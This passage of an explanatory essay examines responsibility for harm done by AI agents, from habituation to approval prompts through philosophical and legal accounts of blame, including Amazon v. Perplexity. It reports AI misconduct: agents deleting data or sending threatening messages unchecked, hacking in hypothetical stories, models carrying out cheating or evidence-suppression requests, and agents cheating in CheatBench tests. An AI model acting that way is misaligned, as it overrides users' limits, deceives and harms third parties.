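Approval prompts are supposed to correct these misunderstandings, but people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Researchers had already found this effect, called habituation, with browser and security warnings. Anthropic initially reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which the company published in August 2026, reports 97%.

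Most of the steps that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Rejections are better evidence of attention. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they evidently read some of what they were shown. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command, so we would expect more rejections even if people paid equal attention to both.

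Anthropic also reports an experiment in which the correct decision was known. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

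The decline looks like habituation, but habituation can't explain why five out of six testers missed the danger early on. Perhaps they never read the prompts closely, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also replacing human review with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to publish an unflattering figure for human review. People guarding their own files may well catch dangerous commands more often, but their rate would have to be several times higher to be reassuring.

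Many programmers say they don't always read an agent's permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of using an agent to save time. Reading every request with full attention would use up much of the time saved.

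Permission prompts are also becoming less common. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer will usually recognise such a change, but a lay user may not know that a request involves one.

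### What experience and expertise change

Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

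*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on the same data, is more sceptical and points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rise of four percentage points could reflect closer attention, but people who no longer approve each step have fewer other chances to object, so they would need to interrupt more just to keep the same control. The figures for experienced users also come only from people who kept using the product, and anyone who had a disaster early on may have left before becoming experienced.

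Stepping in also works better when a mistake can be undone. A programmer can watch an agent edit a file and reverse a bad edit, but nobody can stop an email that has already been sent. Most of Anthropic's evidence comes from software engineering, where keeping old versions is normal practice. A lay user who copied the experts' habits while letting an agent handle payments or messages would be taking a larger risk than the experts do.

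In Salerno and colleagues' survey of programmers, 73% claimed to fully understand their agent's behaviour, but 63% said they sometimes doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees, who had more time to explain themselves, described their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood "only observable things". Experts know better than other users where to look, and 74% of those surveyed manually review an agent's changes, but many still don't understand what the agent does out of sight.

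Knowledge of the task seems to help more than knowledge of computers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate how well each user understood the task at hand. Novices achieved success that the record could verify, such as a program passing its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for everyone from intermediate users upwards. Occupation made less difference. People in software jobs succeeded in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. An accountant who knows exactly which accounts must balance may therefore direct an agent better than a programmer who doesn't. (The ratings are partly circular, since they depended on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, and a user who catches errors is also more likely to succeed.)

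Experts also get more work out of a single instruction. Their prompts set off about 12 actions on average, compared with about five for novices. Users of all kinds made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Experts therefore give better directions, but each prompt covers a longer stretch of work, and they still leave most of the decisions about method to the agent.

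Familiarity with AI in general may make some errors worse. In Wu and colleagues' study, people who knew more about AI and used it more were more willing to share data. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed it to run any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or run other commands. A programmer who writes such a rule has probably accepted the risk for convenience, but a lay user who clicks "don't ask again" may think they have agreed to something small.

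No study here gives lay users and experts the same test, and comparing results across studies can mislead. Yan's participants, who had no software background, refused 60% of the excessive actions when they had to approve each one, while Anthropic's professional testers stopped fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands. These results don't show that lay people are better supervisors, because the two groups worked under different conditions. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they saw 18 actions described in plain language, including any recipient or price. The testers were busy with coding work and had to notice a single bad command among many ordinary ones. The difference suggests that workload and the wording of prompts can matter more than the user's training.

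### Which misunderstandings could excuse a user

Misunderstanding an agent does not necessarily excuse a user. A driver who gets the speed limit wrong because of an incorrect sign has a better excuse than one who never looked. The user's excuse likewise depends on whether the product caused the error, whether the user could easily have corrected it, and whether the user still believed it after a fair warning. How much weight morality and the law give to ignorance is a separate question.

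Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a product's presentation contributes to users' mistakes. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the file name suggests nothing wrong, but the file contains the full invoice records. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four kinds of approval screen. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a short conventional prompt, and 24% with a screen that repeated the original restriction, listed the file's history and explained the combined effect.

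More than half of the unsafe approvals in this study apparently depended on information missing from the screen. Users can't fairly be expected to infer from the name "report.csv" what the agent put in the file. The better screen also slowed the median decision from 16 seconds to 33, and people approved slightly fewer of the safe requests (86% instead of 92%). Most of the benefit seems to have come from the added information rather than its arrangement. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that when a provider shows users only the next step, many of the resulting errors are as much the provider's as the user's.

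Users can avoid other errors without technical knowledge. Anybody who gives an agent access to their email can ask what is the worst thing it could send, and anybody can see that burglars could learn from a public post about a trip that the house is empty. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. Those in the second group may have had reasons, such as not caring about that piece of data, but they can't claim that they misunderstood. Davidov, by contrast, could not have worked out that approving the removal of temporary files might lead to the loss of a folder of photographs unless he already knew how such commands go wrong.

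Warnings help less than one might hope. Wu and colleagues attached the same general warning to every question, and nearly everybody still overshared. The study had no group without the warning, so we can't tell whether it helped a little, but a warning that never changes is easy to stop reading and doesn't identify the doubtful item. The more informative screen in Hossain and colleagues' study was in effect a warning about one particular act, and users still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. A user who approves an action despite a clear statement that it will send the invoices outside the company has a much weaker excuse than one who ignores a standing notice that agents make mistakes.

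An error that most people make even after a warning is poor evidence that any one of them was unusually careless. If 86% of professional testers miss a dangerous command, a lay user can be expected to miss one too. But a common error can still be blameworthy, as speeding is. Users who know they stop reading the prompts after a while can't do much about their attention at the fiftieth prompt, but they can decide beforehand not to give the agent access to their only copy of the family photographs.

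## Moral blame when the user did not choose the means

Philosophers have traditionally excused people who lacked control over their actions or did not understand them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which discusses agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, lists two conditions for moral responsibility: freedom from coercion and an understanding of one's intentions and their consequences. A user who names a goal and leaves the method to an agent meets both conditions to some extent, but less fully than a crane operator does.

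Control comes in degrees. Someone who lets a dog off the lead beside a field of sheep decides to risk a chase, though not which sheep the dog will chase. Heyneman had this kind of control when he let his agent send messages overnight.

Users can meet the knowledge condition without foreseeing every detail. They need only know the kind of harm that could follow, such as an embarrassing email, just as the host of a loud party in a flat with thin walls need not know which neighbour will wake up. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* compares users to people who delegate authority but remain responsible for foreseeable actions. This comparison counts against blaming Alice, who could hardly have foreseen that signing up for a class would involve hacking.

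Blame also depends on what the user cared about. Suppose Alice's agent had woken her to ask whether it should break into the cloud service. A user who would have been appalled differs morally from one who would have said yes, even if both typed the same request. A user may leave the method open because they trust the agent to behave decently, or because they don't want to know how it got the result.

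### The responsibility gap

Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap", contrasted ordinary machines with ones that learn and act on their own. We hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible for the results if the machine does what its manual describes, but not if its brakes fail without warning, because the operator no longer had enough control. Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns and acts on its own can in principle predict its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his conclusion: the less people can directly control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. He still thought it unrealistic to give up such machines.

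Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon did something we would call a war crime in a human soldier, Sparrow argued, we could not fairly hold anyone responsible, because the programmers designed it to make its own decisions, the commanding officer did not choose the victims, and it makes little sense to punish a machine. Sparrow also held that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

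The gap argument fits Alice's case fairly well if we replace the programmers, the officer and the weapon with the provider, the user and the agent. But someone may have relevant foresight even when the details of a loss are unpredictable. A provider can't predict which user will lose what, but it can run tests like those of Huang and colleagues, in which agents rarely kept to unstated limits, and then expect some losses of that kind among its customers. Lay users rarely have such evidence, so the gap argument is a better excuse for them than for the provider.

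Several philosophers have replied that we can trace responsibility back to the decision to use the machine. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the case for a gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. In his view, they can be responsible because they are in command. By the same reasoning, a user who decides whether an agent runs has some responsibility for what it does. The analogy is imperfect, since armies train their commanders and expect them to understand their weapons.

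Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggested that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A general who does this has some idea how much harm they might have to answer for, but a lay user who agrees to answer for an agent may have none. It seems unfair to hold people to a promise whose content they could not have understood. The proposal suits a company that deploys an agent better than a person who installs one to sort out their inbox.

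Responsibility might also be shared among several people. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that humans have meaningful control over an autonomous system only if at least one person involved in its design or use can understand what it may do and can see that others may fairly hold them to account for it. A lay user often can't meet the first requirement, but somebody at the provider usually can, which fills many apparent gaps in responsibility without adding to the user's blame.

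Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that technology creates a responsibility gap, because he regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new participants, including machines. Whether or not we accept his view, "responsibility" covers several things. We may want to blame someone, to hear an explanation, to get an official to answer to the public, or to have someone prevent the next accident. There may be no one to blame even when the other demands can be met. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than a bystander does, and we would think less of him if he simply drove on. Alice may likewise owe the strangers a warning that their data has leaked, even if she deserves no blame for the leak.

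Tracing blame back to the decision to delegate requires that something was wrong with that decision, and delegating a task is usually harmless. A user who knew the decision was reckless has no excuse, but one who didn't know may still be at fault, depending on why they didn't know.

### When ignorance is no excuse

Holly Smith set out the problem in 1983 with the example of a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He meant well, but he had not read the medical journal that would have warned him. Smith called such an earlier failure a "benighting act", and asked whether blame for it extends to the harm that follows. A user is in a similar position if they connect an agent to every file on a laptop without checking the settings, then ask it a month later to tidy up. The request was innocent, and any fault lies in the earlier failure to check the settings.

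Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, writing between 1997 and 2004, argued from such cases that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. They are to blame for that only if they did something blameworthy earlier, such as skipping a precaution. If they skipped it because they didn't know it mattered, the same question arises about that ignorance. Blame must therefore trace back to a moment when the person knew they were doing wrong and did it anyway. Rosen thought we can seldom be confident that there was such a moment.

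If this is right, few lay users deserve blame for what their agents do. The exceptions would be people who thought they ought to check what the agent could reach and didn't bother. Trained operators are more likely to deserve blame, because someone has told them what to check, so if they skip a check they are more likely to know they should have done it.

Most people judge each other more strictly than this. In 2008 William FitzPatrick replied to Rosen that people can be culpable for their ignorance even if they never knowingly did wrong. In his view, they are culpable if we could reasonably have expected them to avoid or correct the ignorance, given their abilities and opportunities, and they failed to do so through a vice such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to get a deposit back from a landlord, gives it an email account, and doesn't check the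 account for a week, during which the agent sends forty increasingly threatening messages. The tenant may never have thought they had a duty to check, but FitzPatrick could still blame them for not caring enough to look.

In his 2009 book *Who Knew?*, George Sher also defended blame for pure lapses. In one of his examples, a mother collecting her children from school is delayed by a problem there and forgets the dog she has left in a hot car. She did not choose to neglect the dog, but Sher holds her responsible because her lapse fell below a standard that applied to her and arose from her own character and habits of attention. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder, forgetting that it holds the only copy of their photographs, is in a similar position.

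FitzPatrick and Sher seem closer to the truth than Zimmerman and Rosen, whose argument would excuse many careless people. But FitzPatrick and Sher both need a standard of what people ought to notice, and that standard is unsettled for AI agents. The untrained lorry driver is an easy case because everybody knows that driving a lorry requires training, and there is no such common knowledge about using agents. We can still blame lay users for ignoring what they would know from ordinary experience, such as the need to check occasionally on somebody who sends messages in their name, but it is harder to blame them for misunderstanding the software.

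### Goals that invite cheating

In the cases so far, the user wanted an honest result, but an open-ended instruction can also be a convenient way to profit from wrongdoing without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people use machines this way. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one US cent for each pip they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

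In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. In a second study, with 801 participants, delegation was optional. About half of those offered a program used it, and they were about as honest as those who had been required to delegate. The table also includes a later study in which people wrote instructions in ordinary language.

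| How the reports were made | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entered each result | About 95% |
| By rules | Stated what to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| By training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest example for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |
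| In ordinary language (separate study) | Wrote a short instruction | About 75% |

In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, compares delegation to sending a drone into a shop to fetch an item instead of shoplifting it yourself. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people want to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague goal helps because they never have to describe the cheating. Even writing explicit rules reduced honesty, which the researchers had not expected.

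The three ways of instructing the program differed in more than vagueness. Writing six rules takes more thought than turning a dial, and only the dial came with a respectable label like "maximize profit". In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues therefore gave all 788 participants a dial and let half of them preview exactly what the program would report at each setting. Those participants used the preview, trying 7.5 settings on average compared with 2.8 in the other group, but they cheated just as much.

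When the dial ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating", 20% of participants chose the most dishonest setting, compared with 31% under the original labels. The share who chose complete honesty rose from 11% to 30%.

This matters for the knowledge condition because, if people had cheated only through not knowing what the program would do, the preview should have reduced the cheating. Many seem to have been willing to get the money dishonestly as long as nobody called it dishonest. People like that can't excuse themselves by saying they chose only the goal, since they would have chosen it even if they had known the means.

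### Dishonest requests in ordinary words

The dial experiments don't show that typing a request to an agent has the same effect. Köbis and colleagues tested ordinary language separately, with 390 participants who each reported some rolls themselves, wrote an instruction for a human and wrote another for a chatbot. They then stated what they had expected each agent to report. By this measure, about 25% of the instructions requested cheating, roughly the same as when people wrote rules and far below the 85% or so who cheated with the dial. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

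Köbis and colleagues listed natural language among the methods that let people give vague commands and leave the machine to fill in an unethical strategy, but their own results only weakly support that idea. A person typing instructions can be vague ("do whatever is best for me") or explicit ("report exactly what you see"), whereas the dial has no setting for someone who wants to make as much money as they honestly can.

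The comparison between methods is also indirect, because different people took part in each study. Those in the language study had watched short videos of honest and dishonest instructions before writing their own, which may have encouraged them to be explicit. The 25% figure is based on the writers' own account. Independent raters who read the same instructions thought 40% asked for cheating, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have understated their dishonesty, or the raters may have read too much into innocent wording. Either is possible when an instruction is ambiguous, so some users may still benefit from deniability even if ordinary language doesn't make most people less honest.

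A further study used a tax-reporting task instead of dice. The 695 participants included in the analysis earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. They wrote one instruction for a human and one for a machine. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and neither human raters nor a language model detected it in the instructions.

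Human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded to a dishonest request. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that only 42% of human agents carried out requests for full cheating in the dice game, compared with 93% for GPT-4, although the humans earned a bonus for doing what the writer expected. In the tax study the figures were 26% and 61%. About 35% of responses in that study were fully honest whether a human or a machine had received the request, but humans often compromised by hiding only some of the income, which machines seldom did.

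A person asked to cheat may well refuse, and an employee's reluctance may make whoever asked think again. Users of these models mostly lacked that check. The lack of a refusal doesn't excuse a user who asked for cheating, because they got what they wanted. It matters more for a user who wrote carelessly and relied on the agent to object, as a colleague might have.

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with current ones. Newer tests of other wrongdoing give mixed results. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents instructed to suppress evidence of fraud and violence for a company's benefit. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied in nine of ten trials and GLM 4.7 in all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also always refused, but had carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating in Köbis and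 colleagues' dice game. The seriousness of the request evidently matters as well as the age of the model, so a user who has seen an agent refuse one crime can't assume that it will refuse a smaller dishonesty.

Users can reduce the risk with a few words. Köbis and colleagues found that the most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instruction. In *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating by recent agents, reminders such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially but not reliably prevent it. Adding a ban is therefore a sensible precaution, though most people would assume they didn't need to ask for honesty.

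Small changes of wording can also affect an agent's behavior in ways that no ordinary user would guess. In one *CheatBench* task, the researchers originally asked agents to beat the best chess programs. Cheating fell sharply when they instead asked agents to show their chess ability against other players. Both requests are innocent, so a user who happened to choose the first would be no more to blame, even though that wording made cheating more likely.

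### How observers divide the blame

Observers judge users much more harshly when the instruction names a wrongful method. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user told it only to make money, and it chose the method. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. The user's average rating fell from 86.7 in the first version to 49.7 in the second, while the AI's rose from 47.4 to 73.7.

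The first user wanted a crime and the second apparently did not. Because their intentions differed as well as their wording, the comparison does not show that vagueness alone halves the blame. A better test would include a precise but innocent instruction that accidentally leads to harm.

In a third version, the AI decided to seek power and hacked the accounts to get it. The user had chosen neither the goal nor the means, but participants still gave the user an average blame rating of 49.4. They may have blamed the user for starting such a system at all, or some may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

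Details unrelated to the user's conduct also affected the blame ratings. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had failed to run safety checks, participants blamed the user less for a vague instruction, even though this user had also left the system unsupervised. In another experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The average blame for the user who asked only for money was 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the AI was described as a single system. A user's reputation after an accident may therefore depend partly on how much technical detail news reports include.

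In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault as percentages. Each judged two of four stories, one of which involved an AI system that deleted business data. Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 36% gave some fault to the AI itself at least once. One explained that the AI "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first".

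Participants also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. These answers predicted fairly well who would receive more fault. After participants were told that an AI could not bear legal fault, a party judged to meet more of these conditions received at least as much fault as one judged to meet fewer in 84% of comparisons. The figure was about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random.

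Training usually increases both a person's duty and their ability to prevent harm, so we expect jurors to assign more fault to a trained operator than to a lay user. This prediction remains untested because none of these experiments varied the user's expertise.

People also disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people who see an AI as having a mind are more likely to blame it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports a failed attempt to change how autonomous an AI seemed, but participants' explanations suggested that the most important factor was whether they thought machines could be blamed at all. In work by Louis Longin and colleagues, described in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, participants strongly regarded AI assistants as tools but still gave them a share of the responsibility.

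### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take most of the blame despite having had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, called this a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the system and the companies behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

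The operators Elish discusses were professionals whose employers had put them in charge of automation. Like them, lay users are close to the harm and have limited control over it. But a lay user also chooses the goal and expects to benefit from it, whereas a pilot flies the plane for others. The public may also forgive a beginner for a mistake it would not accept from a pilot.

Some experiments suggest that people hold a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human worked with an AI rather than another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague, and about something that went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants. The story did not show which of the two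 was at fault. Participants assigned the employee between 7 and 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the colleague was an AI. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to blame somebody else.

Nyilasy and colleagues found evidence that participants held the human more responsible because they saw the AI as less free to choose. This may not hold for an agent that visibly chose its own method. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, where the AI's choice was explicit, participants blamed the AI more than the user. The employee in Nyilasy and colleagues' study was also a professional working alongside the AI, not someone who had typed a request and left it to run unattended. Their finding probably applies better to staff who must sign off on an agent's work than to lay users.

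Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing the crumple zone for users, because they could see where participants moved the blame once the AI was excluded. Of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault, 48 then gave the user a noticeably larger share, so in those verdicts the company that supplied the AI did not absorb all of the AI's fault. One participant had assigned 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then raised the user's share to 45%.

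Much of this increase could come from arithmetic, since the remaining shares had to grow to add up to 100%. When the researchers allowed for that, the user took on extra blame in 16 of 95 verdicts, and the victim did in 13. Those 95 were a minority of the verdicts in the study, because most participants had never blamed the AI. The results show that some people shift blame from a machine to its user, but not that lay users generally take most of the blame.

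A user is a moral crumple zone only if they receive more blame than they deserve. Someone who tells an agent to get money "by any means" is fairly blamed if the agent commits fraud. The term fits Davidov better. His click was the last recorded human decision before the loss, so people could easily treat it as the cause, although he says it approved a different step. Approval prompts can create this situation whenever a company asks people to confirm steps they are unlikely to understand, because the log will record their consent whether or not they could have prevented the harm.

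## When the law treats an agent's act as the user's own

Before a court decides whether a user was careless, it often has to decide whose act caused the harm. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating what an agent did as the act of a particular person or company. Attribution doesn't depend on blame. If a shop assistant agrees to sell a sofa for £300, the shop has sold it for £300, even if the owner's instructions were sensible.

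Lawyers compare AI agents either to tools, such as a hammer or a web browser, or to people who work for somebody else. Whatever a tool does is its user's act, but if the agent is like a person working for the user, the user answers for its acts only within limits, such as the authority the user gave it. American law has traditionally treated software as a tool. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) cites the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of that law, which calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

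### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important decision so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit issued on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site, and only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

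Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary (temporary) injunction against Perplexity. The court thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

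When Perplexity appealed, the judges had trouble finding the right analogy. According to a report of the hearing carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. If so, Perplexity itself is accessing those computers and may need its own permission. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's computers.

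The court lifted the injunction and took a view close to Perplexity's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The CFAA carries criminal penalties as well as civil ones. If Perplexity were breaking it, a customer who told the Assistant to buy a kettle might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding a crime. The judges did not think Congress had intended that.

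The judges limited their decision, stating that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, or whether a provider that exercised more control over its agent would count as accessing a website itself. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider later that month (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

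### What the ruling means for users

The court cleared Perplexity by deciding that the user, rather than Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asked what this means for the user. Could Amazon now bring a hacking claim against its own customers?

Such a claim looks weak because a customer with a valid account is allowed to use the site. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may look up information doesn't break the CFAA by doing so for a forbidden purpose. Wu argues that using a forbidden tool should make no difference either. But the Court left open whether limits written in contracts or policies could ever matter under the statute. The criminal risk to users is small, but it depends on more than this one case.

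A contract claim is more realistic. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said its decision did not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. It won an appeal under the CFAA in 2022, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against it. A shopper is much more likely to lose an account than to face a claim like that. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers whose use of agents breaks its rules, although Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had done so to anyone using the Assistant.

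Amazon has since begun to warn users directly. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that in September Amazon blocked Muse, a new agent from Meta, and told people who had sent Muse shopping that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Few customers will have read those conditions, but someone who sees this message and then tries to get round the block can no longer claim not to know the rule.

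The ruling also makes the user's legal position depend on where the agent runs, which few users would notice. Wu points out that many agents now run on the provider's computers instead of the user's. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. Two people could type the same sentence and receive the same kettle, but a court might find that the first user accessed Amazon and that the second user's provider did. This may be a sensible way to read a statute about breaking into computers, but it would be a poor general test of responsibility, because both users wanted the same thing and knew equally little about how they would get it.

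Wu would instead ask whose task the agent was carrying out. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's right to enter a website, unless the website showed that the provider had used a particular visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. This test would treat the two kettle buyers alike and make it harder for either to argue that the visit was the provider's.

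### Authority and control

Wu's test comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to book a venue for the staff party. The assistant has actual authority to do what a reasonable assistant would take the manager's words and conduct to allow, along with whatever the task requires. That probably includes paying an ordinary deposit but not hiring an extravagant venue.

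Apparent authority depends on what the manager conveyed to the hotel. If the manager introduced the assistant as the person in charge of events but privately set a £1,000 limit, the hotel may be able to hold the company to a £3,000 booking, because it had no way of knowing about the limit. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) applies this idea to companies that present an AI system as able to make deals. Gervais and Nay argue that if a customer reasonably relies on that, the company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by saying that the AI exceeded its authority.

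An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, but someone who hires an independent contractor usually doesn't have to pay for the contractor's carelessness. To tell employees from contractors, courts applying the control test look mainly at whether the person paying can direct how the work is done. A restaurant can tell a waiter how to carry the soup, but a homeowner doesn't tell a plumber how to join two pipes.

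An employer's liability also ends when an employee abandons the work for purposes of their own. If a delivery driver stops for a sandwich, lawyers call this a detour, and the employer generally remains liable for an accident on the way. If the driver takes the van to the seaside for the weekend, that is a "frolic", a term from the English case of *Joel v. Morison* (1834), and the employer generally isn't liable.

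These rules conflict on how autonomy affects responsibility. Leaving the method to a contractor tends to protect the client. But Gervais and Nay argue that greater autonomy usually shifts risk towards the person who delegates, because anyone who gives another discretion accepts the risk of how they will use it. They think this is especially true of AI because the people who deploy it often understand it better than those who deal with it.

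Superior knowledge is a good reason to hold an airline responsible for its agent's mistakes, but not most lay users. A shop that receives orders from thousands of agents may know far more about their mistakes than the person who sent one to buy a kettle. The lay user still chose to delegate and gets the benefit, which is some reason to make them bear the risk.

### Yao's framework

Yao uses the rules about contractors and frolics to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. The four questions described earlier about the log help a court classify the harmful step, and the table shows the results.

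| What happened | Closest comparison | Who would normally be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The user controlled each step | A tool | Whoever is at fault under ordinary law, including the maker if the tool was defective |
| The agent chose an unapproved way of pursuing the user's goal | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer that failed to limit the agent, and sometimes also a user who knowingly gave it broad powers |
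| The agent pursued a goal of its own | An employee on a frolic | The developer, without proof of carelessness |
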